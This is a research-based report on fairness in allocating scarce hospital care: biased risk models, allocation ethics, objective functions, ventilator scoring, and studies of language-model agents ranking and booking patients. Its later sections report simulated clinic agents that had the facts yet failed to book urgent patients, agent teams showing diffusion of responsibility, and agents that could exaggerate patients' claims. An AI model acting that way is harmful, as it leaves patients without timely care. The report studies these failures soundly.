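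People who see doctors often may look sicker than they are. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries as predictors. These don't cause strokes, but they show that someone uses a lot of healthcare. Two people with the same risk of stroke could get different scores because one goes to the doctor more.

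*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models predicted deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks less accurately for people of lower socioeconomic status. Sparser records for these patients could explain the difference, but so could other causes. VitalCare, the Korean deterioration alert, creates a similar risk inside the hospital when it fills in a normal result for a blood test the patient has never had.

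Incomplete records also weaken the proposed fix for the care-management model. Chronic conditions are a better label than cost, but records include only those that someone has diagnosed. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness than White patients, a model trained on diagnoses will still underestimate Black patients' needs.

### Past decisions as labels

A model trained on staff decisions can learn the staff's mistakes, such as sending Black patients with severe conditions to the fast track for minor cases more often than others.

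TriageGO predicts outcomes instead of copying nurses' grades, but two of its outcomes, hospital admission and intensive care, also depend on staff decisions. Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, but doctors admit 40 from the first group and 30 from the second. A model that can tell the groups apart, even indirectly, will learn that the second group has a lower chance of admission. It will also look accurate when tested on the hospital's records, because those records contain the same bias.

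Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look safe. Narayanan and colleagues describe an older model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who had asthma than for those who didn't. The pattern was real, but only because the hospital had sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it could have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk. Researchers caught the problem before anyone used the model.

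Deterioration alerts could develop the same fault when developers retrain them. If nurses respond to an alert and prevent a cardiac arrest, the records show a patient who had worrying readings but no arrest. An alert retrained on those records could learn to treat such readings as less dangerous. How much this distorts current tools is unknown.

### Would clinicians do better alone?

Removing the software would leave the decision to people who have biases of their own. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research showing that doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and tolerance of pain differently. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

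Their own study is one of the few to compare human and algorithmic allocation directly. The hospital's care-management programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and they simulated other ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients enrolled | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors saw the risk information | 19.2% | 3.3% |
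| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Doctors' choices were little better than picking at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between doctors' choices (19.2%) and random picks (18.3%) could easily be chance (P = 0.83). The model trained on illness would have enrolled patients with more than twice as many active chronic conditions in total.

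The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. Eligibility rules also affected who could enrol, and doctors may have chosen patients they thought the programme would help most, which a count of illnesses doesn't measure. The doctors also had the biased scores, so the study doesn't show how they would have chosen without them.

The liver scheme suggests the opposite, since the age gap in waiting times was much smaller before the national score. But the earlier regional systems also used a formula, based on the severity of liver disease, so the comparison isn't simply between people and software. The TriageGO rollout, which reportedly narrowed a racial gap, combined nurses with software. The choice of label seems to matter more than whether a person or a program makes the first ranking.

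A formula is much easier to test than a doctor's judgement, because anyone with access to it can enter two patients who differ only in age and compare their scores. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old waiting for a liver, discovered the age bias through a web app that a surgeon's research team had built to calculate the score. Health officials had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand how the score worked. But a mistake in a national formula affects patients at every hospital, and Meredith found that her doctors couldn't override the score and she had no way to appeal.

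## What does clinical ethics count as fair, and how can it become an objective?

The five-year limit in the UK's liver score was partly a judgement about whose survival matters. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". Medical data can show how long each patient would live with a new liver, but it can't settle alone whether the liver should go to the patient who would gain the most years or the one closest to death.

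Persad and colleagues examine eight principles for allocating scarce treatments. Most leave out something that matters, so they work only in combination with others. Two take account of something that shouldn't matter, and Persad and colleagues would drop them.

### Eight ways to choose between two patients

In the invented hospital, the free bed could go to Mrs Ortiz, who is 84 and has waited eleven hours, or to Mr Bell, who is 50, has waited two hours and is getting worse.

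Two patients can't share a bed, so treating them equally means giving them equal chances of getting it. A lottery does this quickly and is hard to corrupt, but it gives the same odds to someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months. First come, first served would give Mrs Ortiz the bed. Persad and colleagues reject this rule because people with money, information and good transport tend to arrive first, while others are at work or looking after children.

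The American Medical Association (AMA) has also moved away from first come, first served. It accepted that rule between patients with similar claims in its earlier *Opinion 2.03*, but prefers a lottery in *Crisis standards of care*. A lottery makes sense for ventilators, but less so for a waiting room, because calling patients in random order would leave the average wait unchanged and make the longest waits longer.

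Priority to the worst off can mean treating the sickest first, as emergency departments do, which probably favours Mr Bell. One objection is that this ignores how much treatment will help. Persad and colleagues also object that, in a lasting shortage, it passes over people who are healthier now but will be just as ill later, when it may be impossible to save them. This is the other principle they reject, though they accept that it makes more sense when a shortage is temporary. Shortages of ward beds often are, since a patient who doesn't get a bed tonight may well get one tomorrow. But in a hospital where patients board every night, the shortage is more like the lasting shortage of livers for transplant.

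The worst off could instead be those who have lived the fewest years, which again favours Mr Bell. But this rule, applied strictly, would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which most people think is wrong.

Greatest total benefit can mean saving the most lives or the most years of life. These goals conflict when a hospital can save either one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. Both versions ignore who gets the benefit. Some systems also adjust years for quality of life. One measure used in the NHS counted ten years with moderately impaired mobility as 8.5 healthy years. Someone who is used to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else, but this adjustment would rank them lower.

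Finally, a hospital could favour people for their usefulness to others. If Mr Bell were an intensive care nurse in a pandemic, treating him first might save other patients. If Mrs Ortiz had once donated a kidney, she might deserve priority in return. The danger is that somebody has to judge what people are worth. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that allocated scarce dialysis machines favoured parents and churchgoers.

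Persad and colleagues combine several principles in their complete lives system. It gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment, and also considers prognosis and the number of lives saved. It uses lotteries between similar patients and considers usefulness only in public health emergencies. They deny that this is unfair to older people, because everyone who is 65 was once 25. That reply works better for people who live their whole lives under the system than for Mrs Ortiz, who would lose priority at 84 without having had it at 25. The system is meant for treatments such as donated hearts, and Persad and colleagues say it would be premature to use it for health care as a whole. It would therefore be a poor basis for bed software.

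The AMA's *Allocating limited health care resources* bases allocation on medical need, which includes urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and change in quality of life. It gives first priority to patients whom treatment would save from premature death or an extremely poor outcome. It rules out considering social worth, perceived obstacles to treatment, a patient's contribution to the illness and past use of resources. Read literally, the exclusion of past use would forbid ranking patients by their previous medical bills. The AMA's earlier opinion also ruled out age. The current one doesn't mention age but excludes "other non-medical characteristics". Persad and colleagues would reply that living a complete life is itself a health outcome.

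### Agreeing on how to decide

Since people disagree about these principles, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed conditions for a fair process. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, list four:

- Publicity: the grounds for a decision are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the decision rests on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant.
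- Revision: new evidence or arguments can change the decision.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

*Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* applies the conditions to one hospital's choices and describes the third condition as including a way to resolve disputes.

The liver scheme only partly met these conditions. Its policy was public, but patients couldn't appeal, and the five-year limit stayed in place despite years of objections.

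A fair process makes a decision legitimate but not necessarily right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to accepting a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial while still believing the defendant did it. Persad and colleagues agree that process matters but say it can't guarantee a just result. A committee could publish its reasons, hear appeals and still adopt a rule that is bad for disabled patients. Daniels and Sabin partly allow for this by requiring that decisions not be discriminatory, but that requirement comes from outside the process.

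### When nurses' time is what runs out

Most of this literature concerns things that a patient either gets or doesn't, such as an organ. Nursing time is different because a nurse can give each patient a little less of it, often without anyone recording a decision.

Scott, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Resource allocation and rationing in nursing care*, cite a review in which 55% to 98% of nursing staff, depending on the study, left at least one task unfinished. They argue that hospitals ration care when they cut the number of nurses on a ward, even if they don't call it rationing. Doctors often have explicit rules about who can get an expensive treatment, but managers still expect nurses to give everyone full care. Each nurse therefore has to choose what to drop, usually in a hurry and alone. Those choices may reflect the nurse's own biases, and nobody reviews them.

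Software can add to this problem. In the invented hospital, a bed tool could fill the free bed and leave the ward short of nursing time, but Dana would have to decide whose care to cut.

Scott and colleagues want hospitals to state their rationing principles openly and support the staff who apply them. They also want hospitals to check first whether rationing is necessary, since better teamwork or organising care differently might avoid some of it.

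Tønnessen, Scott and Nortvedt (2020), in *Safe and competent nursing care*, propose a minimum standard that no shortage should override. They reject a fixed number, such as one shower a week, because some patients need a shower every day. This makes the standard harder to put into software, which would need an estimate of each patient's minimum. They also say that only nurses have the knowledge to set the standard. That is reasonable for judging what is safe, but the public and hospital managers will want a say in what the standard costs.

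Explicit rules might also make the work less distressing. *Ethical challenges nurses faced during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review, reports that nurses had to ration personal care and conversation, and that a lack of protocols for allocating resources added to their distress. But clear rules would probably help only partly, because another review, *When Ethics Hurts*, traces emergency nurses' distress to constant shortages rather than to putting sicker patients first.

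### One patient or all of them

A doctor or nurse usually tries to do the best for the patient in front of them, but also has duties to everyone else. The AMA's *Fair access to limited critical care resources* gives the example of a drug in short supply. Extending one patient's prescription from 30 days to 90 may leave two other patients each without a month's supply. The doctor could justify the extension if the patient would be in unusual danger without the drug on day 31 and had no reasonable alternative. It becomes harder to justify as the shortage gets worse.

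*Care and justice reasoning in nurses' everyday ethics* describes two ways of thinking about such cases. Care reasoning starts from one person's situation, in as much detail as possible. Justice reasoning looks for a solution that would suit all similar cases. A nurse at a bedside needs both, but an optimiser that assigns beds across a hospital uses only justice reasoning.

Legal scholars and ethicists disagree about how far doctors themselves should balance the two duties. *A Defense of Physicians' Gatekeeping Role* argues that they should, because the US can't control health costs without some rationing at the bedside. Critics usually reply that patients need to trust their doctor, so society should set the limits in advance. Another objection is that money saved on one patient may never reach another. This objection is weaker for beds and nurses, because a bed that one patient doesn't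 get is free for another that same evening.

The conflict affects whom an AI agent should work for. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes agents that could help clinicians and others that could advocate for patients. Suppose Mrs Ortiz's family gives her an agent that messages the bed office every hour. If this works, Mr Bell waits longer. If he gets an agent too, the two agents may cancel each other out, and staff have twice as many messages to read. Patients without an agent fall behind both. As with first come, first served, people with more resources get ahead.

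An agent that represents one patient can reasonably argue for that patient, as a relative would, but it shouldn't exaggerate. Persad and colleagues report that some transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs. An agent that allocates beds for the whole hospital has to give patients with nobody speaking for them the same weight as other patients.

A hospital shouldn't use the same agent to represent patients and assign beds. If Mrs Ortiz thinks an agent is on her side, she might tell it that she could manage at home if she had to. An agent that also assigned beds could use this as a reason to give her bed to someone else. At the least, patients should know whom an agent works for before they talk to it.

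### Ten nurse hours

To build any of these principles into software, someone has to write them as an objective or a rule. The simplest objective is total benefit. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, writes it as

maximise the sum of x(i, j) × u(i, j),

where x(i, j) is 1 if patient i gets resource j and 0 if not, and u(i, j) is the expected improvement in that patient's health. The number of patients who get each resource can't exceed its capacity.

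In Ferzana's simulation, 500 patients compete for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. Choosing patients by expected benefit scored 18% to 25% higher than choosing those above a risk threshold, with equally accurate predictions. This is unsurprising because the score is based largely on the benefit that the winning method maximises. In a real hospital, the benefit of a bed is much harder to estimate than a patient's risk of getting worse. Ferzana also warns that maximising total benefit may be unfair to some groups and suggests adding fairness constraints.

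An invented example shows how much the choice of objective matters. A hospital has ten extra nurse hours to divide between two wards, each with a score for how well its patients are doing. Ward A starts at 60 points and gains 3 for each hour. Ward B starts at 30 and gains 2. If A gets *a* hours, the scores are

A = 60 + 3*a* and B = 30 + 2(10 − *a*).

They add up to 110 + *a*, so each hour that goes to B costs one point of the total.

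| Objective | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's score | B's score | Total | Total given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 0 |
| Highest total with at least 40 for each ward | 5 | 5 | 75 | 40 | 115 | 5 |
| Highest product | 2.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 45 | 112.5 | 7.5 |
| Highest score for the worse-off ward | 0 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 10 |

Maximizing the total leaves B where it started. Helping the worse-off ward first gives B all ten hours, because even then it is still behind A. Here that lowers the total by 10 points out of 120, which many people would accept. But if B gained only 0.1 points an hour, the same rule would still give it all ten hours, raising B from 30 to 31 and leaving the total 29 points below its maximum. This is the objection to treating the sickest patients first when treatment hardly helps them.

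Proportional fairness maximises the product of the scores. The product is (60 + 3*a*)(50 − 2*a*) = 3,000 + 30*a* − 6*a*², which is highest when *a* is 2.5. At that point, one more hour would raise either ward's score by about 4.4%, so moving time between them brings no further proportional gain. Unlike the rule for the worse-off ward, this rule takes account of how much an hour achieves, so A would get all the time if B gained only 0.1 points an hour.

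Proportional fairness also depends on where the scale starts. If the hospital multiplied the wards' gains instead of their total scores, each ward would get five hours, and B's low starting point would no longer count in its favour. So the hospital has to decide whether to share out improvement or make up for existing differences.

The second row of the table works like the minimum standard for nursing care. The software first brings every ward up to the minimum and then maximises the total. If there aren't enough hours to bring every ward up to the minimum, no schedule meets the rule, and someone has to decide in advance what should happen in that case.

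A hospital could also use a weighted sum, in which a point for B counts more than a point for A. Here that gives all ten hours to A if the weight on B's points is below 1.5, and all ten to B if it is above. At a weight of 1.4, an hour given to B is worth 2.8, which is less than the 3 it is worth to A, while at 1.6 it is worth 3.2. On real wards the first extra hour usually helps more than the tenth, so the hours would shift more gradually as the weight changed.

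Ward scores are averages, so none of these objectives protects an individual patient. The patient who most needs a nurse could be on ward A. A hospital that wants to help the worst-off patients has to apply the rule to individual patients, which requires much more data.

### Limits and forbidden criteria

Some principles, such as a cap on waiting, work better as rules that every plan must follow. With a cap of twelve hours, Mrs Ortiz would have to get the free bed within the hour, even if Mr Bell would benefit more from it. Caps can have little downside, as in the Hamburg X-ray simulation, but they don't create capacity. If two patients are about to reach the cap and only one bed is free, the software can't keep both within it. Staff may also respond to a limit by delaying the start of the clock, as happened with England's four-hour target.

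Another kind of rule forbids certain criteria. In the simplest version, two patients who differ only in, say, race or ability to pay must get the same score. This is easy to test, but it isn't enough. The care-management model that favoured White patients would have passed, because it didn't use race.

### Ventilators by points

In spring 2020, US officials feared that COVID-19 patients would need more ventilators than hospitals had. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* explains that all US plans for such a crisis would have replaced first come, first served with priority for the patients most likely to survive. The plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to estimate each patient's chance of survival. SOFA uses blood pressure, oxygen, consciousness and three blood tests to measure how badly a patient's organs are failing.

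Massachusetts added a second principle, saving years of life. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes the point system, in which patients with the fewest points would get ventilators first.

| Points | Organ failure (SOFA score) | Life expectancy apart from the current illness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | More than five years |
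| 1 | Below 6 | – |
| 2 | 6 to 9 | Death likely within five years |
| 3 | 10 to 12 | – |
| 4 | Above 12 | Death likely within one year |

Totals of 1 or 2 meant the highest priority, 3 to 5 intermediate, and 6 to 8 the lowest. The points also determine how the two principles are weighed against each other. A previously healthy patient with a SOFA score of 13 gets 4 points, and so does a patient with a score of 8 who would probably die within five years anyway. They therefore get equal priority, although the first is much less likely to survive the week and the second has fewer years to gain.

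The state's first version, published on 7 April, gave points for existing illnesses. Critics said this would count against disabled people and minority groups, who have more such illnesses on average. Two weeks later the state switched to doctors' estimates of life expectancy, as in the table.

Six Boston-area hospitals scored their intensive care patients in case ventilators ran out, which never happened. Riviello and colleagues analysed the scores of 498 of these patients. Twelve of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest-priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 others (8.1%). That is about six more Black patients than if their rate had matched that of the others, and the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046). Neither part of the score differed significantly by race on its own.

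The researchers also simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone who didn't get one would die. With 104 ventilators, allocation by score caused 76 extra deaths and a lottery caused about 88. With 214 ventilators, the figures were 8 and about 23. The lottery had no consistent advantage for any racial group. In the more severe shortage, however, allocation by score led to extra deaths among 44% of Black patients and 29% of everyone else.

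Such gaps have two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that the score is wrong. In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana and colleagues (2021) tested this at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation, 9.4% of Black patients were wrongly denied the highest priority. Removing creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function whose usual level varies between racial groups, made the score less biased. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which three severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

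The other explanation is that the score is right, but some groups arrive sicker because of poverty, discrimination or worse access to care. The Boston data fit this explanation better. The score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients, but 72% of the Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the White patients. A more accurate score wouldn't remove such a gap. Riviello and colleagues suggest considering an equity weight, which would adjust the points to offset the effects of racism. For example, subtracting one point would move a patient with 6 points from the lowest-priority group to the intermediate one.

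An equity weight would probably reduce the total number of lives saved if it moved ventilators to patients who were less likely to survive. Basing the weight on race would also conflict with the AMA's ban on using non-medical characteristics. Basing it on neighbourhood would avoid that conflict, but might not reach the patients it is meant to help. In Boston, patients from socially vulnerable areas didn't have significantly worse scores than other patients.

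A revised score, SOFA-2, came out in October 2025. Ellen, Hao and colleagues tested it on 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026). How well it separated patients who died from those who survived didn't differ significantly by recorded race, but it did this much less well for people over 75 than for those under 45. Among patients with a score of 10, 24.5% of the older group died in intensive care, compared with 19.3% of the younger group. A ventilator policy that used SOFA-2 alone would treat these patients as equally likely to survive. The hospital had no record of race for 14% of patients. They died at nearly twice the overall rate, so an audit that left them out would miss many of the sickest people.

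### What the formulas leave out

Patients are asked to consent to their own treatment, but not to waiting when another patient is put ahead of them. A right to refuse to wait wouldn't work, because Mrs Ortiz and Mr Bell could each block the other. It is therefore more important that patients can find out what happened and challenge it. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* warns that informed consent is weakened when several agents decide a patient's care on grounds of efficiency and the clinician can't explain the decision.

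The AMA says that patients who are denied a scarce resource should get an explanation of the policy. These patients are easy to identify when the resource is a ventilator, but a patient who waits three more hours on a trolley because software gave the bed to someone else may never learn that there was a choice. The hospital would have to record who came second, as well as who got the bed, to explain the decision.

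Appeals have to be quick, since an appeal about tonight's bed is useless if it succeeds tomorrow. They can also be unfair. If Mrs Ortiz's daughter persuades the charge nurse to change the decision, Mr Bell loses the bed and may have nobody there to argue for him. An appeal should therefore reconsider both patients.

People who agree on the principles may still disagree about how much each should count. In the ward example, suppose a manager thinks B's points should count 1.4 times as much and a nurse prefers 1.6. One weight would send all ten hours to one ward, and the other weight would send them all to the other ward. If they compromise on 1.5, the software scores every split equally. It would help to run the program with every weight that someone seriously defends. The disagreement doesn't matter if the answer is always the same, but if it changes, a person should make the decision and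 give a reason.

Someone also has to choose whose weights to consider. *Who decides who goes first?* argues that this choice should depend on who can best make fair and legitimate decisions. At the Taiwanese hospital that automated its nurses' schedules, managers and informatics specialists set the weights without involving patients or the nurses who would work the shifts.

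## How do language-model agents behave when they divide scarce care?

The managers and specialists in Taiwan chose the weights in their scheduling software, but a language model's priorities come from training, and nobody writes them down. Researchers have to infer them by asking the model to choose between patients and looking for a pattern. So far they have used invented cases or old records, so the answers haven't affected any patient's care.

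### One kidney, two patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 tests that people had already taken. In the first test, each question described two patients by age, daily drinks before the diagnosis and number of dependants, and asked which should get the only kidney. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. The models agreed less with people about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people preferred patients with more.

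A second test compared how the models weighed traits against each other. It paired up eight patients, each aged 30 or 70, who had one drink a month or five a day and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In a weighted sum, this would mean giving one trait so much weight that the others could never outweigh it.

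Each model's answers varied far less than the answers of different people. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while only 0.2% to 6% of a model's answers differed from its usual choice. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it much more often than the models did.

The team then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model correctly predicted 77% of the same people's later decisions, up from 58% before training. A decision tree, a much simpler method, was correct for 78%. Training also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips were for pairs where the person had made a choice.

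It isn't clear that a hospital should want this training to succeed. People's answers penalised drinkers, but the American Medical Association's principles exclude a patient's contribution to the illness from allocation decisions. The models' own priorities aren't necessarily better, because in harder cases they gave more weight than people did to how many hours a patient would work after the transplant, which comes close to judging social worth.

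### Responsible, but still in the lottery

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) looked at blame more directly by testing 12 models, seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. In the test scenario, two patients needed a kidney. Patient A had no unhealthy habits, while Patient B had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking.

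On a scale from 1 to 5, models and people gave Patient B nearly the same average rating for responsibility for the behaviour, at 4.43 and 4.42. But 68% of people then gave the kidney to Patient A, compared with 25% of answers from models without reasoning and 9% from models with it. Most of the models' other answers left the decision to chance. The models' written reasoning usually described Patient B as responsible, then set this aside for the sake of equal treatment.

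This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which models hardly ever flipped a coin. A plausible explanation is that the later study made the two patients medically equal, so blame was the only basis for choosing between them. In the earlier study, a model could have favoured the lighter drinker because the kidney might last longer. The later study also used newer models, which could account for part of the difference. The wording doesn't explain it, because the newer models still chose at random when the option was "flip a coin".

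Hip replacements help separate blame from medical benefit, because smoking doesn't cause the underlying disease but makes recovery harder. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku gave the operation to the non-smoker 85% of the time, although it had always chosen at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment. Across all models, the non-smoker got priority in 23% of hip cases and 16% of kidney cases, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that relied on the average could therefore badly misjudge the model it used.

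Patient B's knowledge of the risks also affected the models' choices more than people's, which hardly changed. Models without reasoning chose Patient A 37% of the time when Patient B had known the risks, but only 13% when Patient B had no access to that information.

A lottery between medically equal patients is consistent with the American Medical Association's guidance, so the models' disagreement with most people isn't necessarily a fault. Hosseini and colleagues are more worried that a doctor who sees a model hold a patient responsible may wrongly assume that its recommendation takes this into account.

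### Would the model give the same answer again?

Language models make more mistakes when they rank a long list of patients at once, so a developer may have the model compare two patients at a time and then combine the answers. Those answers may contradict each other. Suppose a model puts chest pain ahead of a fever, the fever ahead of a broken wrist, and the wrist ahead of the chest pain. No ranking agrees with all three answers, so each patient's place depends on how the software resolves the contradiction.

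Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured this with the coefficient of consistency:

1 − (number of circles) / (largest possible number of circles).

Thirty patients form 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circles. A model that answered at random would produce about 1,015 circles and score 0.09, while one that produced 100 would score 0.91.

They also compared the rankings from separate runs using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two runs on ten patients disagree about 9 of the 45 pairs, tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A program that picked a random order at the start of each run and kept to it would produce no circles, but its rankings would vary from run to run.

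The researchers tested three small, freely available models on records of real emergency visits. The Llama model made the fewest circular judgements but produced the least stable rankings, while the Qwen model made the most circular judgements and produced the most stable rankings. As the researchers included more patients, and so more comparisons for each one, the rankings became more stable, but the share of circular judgements stayed about the same. Asking a model more questions therefore can't make its judgements consistent with each other. Today's largest models may do better, but a hospital would have to check both the stability of their rankings and the share of circular judgements to know.

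### When only the patient's race or sex changes

A model can also be consistently biased, which neither measure would detect. The most direct test is to give it the same record twice, changing only the patient's race, sex or age. Pokharel and colleagues cite *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), which reports "persistent intersectional biases". These depend on a combination of traits, such as race and sex together. They are easy to miss, because a model that grades Black women too low and Black men too high could appear to treat Black patients fairly on average.

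Inconsistent answers make tests for bias harder to interpret. Suppose a model grades 1,000 patients, then grades them again with only the recorded race changed, and 60 grades change. If 60 also change when the records stay the same, the model may just be unreliable. The direction of the changes helps distinguish bias from unreliability. If 30 grades rose and 30 fell, that would suggest noise, while 5 rising and 55 falling would suggest bias.

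### An agent that holds out for more

A model can also act for one patient, like the agent that Mrs Ortiz's family might give her. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied what models accept when they have a stake in the outcome. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and judged its own share. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same cases.

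They used several definitions of fairness. A split is proportional if each of the four pirates gets at least a quarter of the treasure's value, as that pirate sees it. It is envy-free if no pirate would rather have someone else's share. If the treasure is worth $236 to you and you get $73 worth, you have more than your quarter, which is $59. But if another pirate's share is worth $90 to you, the split isn't envy-free. Weaker definitions allow some envy, for instance if ignoring a single item would remove it.

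Most models accepted envy-free splits more often than people did, and accepted all other splits less often. People accepted splits that met only a weaker definition about half the time, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. When a trade would benefit both sides, the models made it over 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for people. A substantial share of people also made trades that helped another player at their own expense, but most models never did.

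When two patients want the only free bed, no allocation is envy-free. Han and colleagues warn that models with very strict standards could block compromises that the people they represent would have accepted. An agent acting for Mr Bell might also refuse to give up his place to someone sicker, even if he would have offered it himself. However, the experiment is only weak evidence of how patients' agents would behave, because it involved pirates' treasure rather than care that patients need to recover.

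### A full clinic with up to 52 agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested patients' agents in a simulated clinic. Over one morning, 17 to 52 people call, and each gets a separate agent. The agents can read charts, leave notes, book and cancel appointments, and message each other. The calendar is already full, so an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone with a routine appointment. The agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient before the deadline and finds the displaced patient a new appointment.

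Dennis Ashfold, one of the invented patients, is 77 and takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A dentist has just given him an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong, so he needs a blood test today. In the easier version of the scenario, he explains this when he calls at eight. In the harder version, he only asks to move next week's routine blood test. At 9:16 his daughter reaches a different agent to ask about her own inhaler, and mentions his antibiotic in passing.

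The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that takes every call. The table shows the percentage of urgent patients for whom both parts of the task succeeded.

| Model | Facts in one call: separate agents | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts scattered: separate agents | Facts scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
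| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

The coordinator did better than separate agents in every comparison, but the reason seemed to differ by model. Separate GPT-5.6-sol agents did nearly as well as the coordinator until the facts were scattered, so their main difficulty was probably combining information. Opus 5 agents did as well with scattered facts as with all the facts in one call, so combining information was not their main difficulty.

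Opus 5 teams did worse when their agents could message each other, succeeding for 69.5% of urgent patients compared with 81.0% without messaging. Agents without messaging could still read each other's notes on patients' charts, which may have been enough for them to coordinate.

### They had the facts and didn't act

When the relevant facts were scattered, Opus 5 agents failed to book 1,034 of 4,180 urgent patients in time. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning. In 57%, the agent that last dealt with the patient already had them.

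Opus 5 agents usually booked these patients for a later day and left routine appointments unchanged. Sonnet 5 agents more often suggested the waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. They also had more trouble gathering information. For over half of the patients they missed, no agent ever had all the facts.

The agents could move routine patients. A memo told them all that urgent need came first, and that they should inform the agent responsible for a booking but didn't need its permission. Mr Ashfold's agent was itself responsible for a suitable appointment, another patient's annual review at 13:00.

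Paliskara and colleagues then gave the agents stricter instructions. Before ending a call without a booking, an agent had to reread the chart and look for a routine visit it could move. It then had to book the patient or write down which clinician had said the patient didn't need to be seen that day. Agents also had to act on news that another caller gave about a patient, and to make the booking before doing anything else.

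With stricter instructions, success across both versions of the test rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Those rates are higher than their coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%, but the coordinators didn't get the stricter instructions and might have improved just as much with them. The improvement shows that unclear priorities caused many of the failures.

Stricter instructions could also lead an agent to move a routine patient to make room for a caller who could safely have waited, much as a deterioration alert with a low threshold sends nurses to stable patients. The score covers only urgent patients, so it wouldn't count these unnecessary moves.

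Some patients lost their agent because the test software shut down any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened often in GPT-5.6-terra teams without messaging. When facts were scattered, 75 calls to these agents went unanswered. At least 63 of the urgent patients called back and got no reply, and none of them got an appointment in time.

### Whose job is it?

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that good behaviour a Claude model had learned individually did not automatically carry over to a team of the same models. One of the reasons appeared to be diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists' term for what happens when people in a group ignore a problem because they expect someone else to deal with it. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a shared document with the safety requirements brought the team's behaviour back to the standard of a single agent.

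Paliskara and colleagues had agents divide a computing budget among researchers. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of the agents did something during the test, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. Adding a lead agent improved results for every team size. With a lead told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single coordinator.

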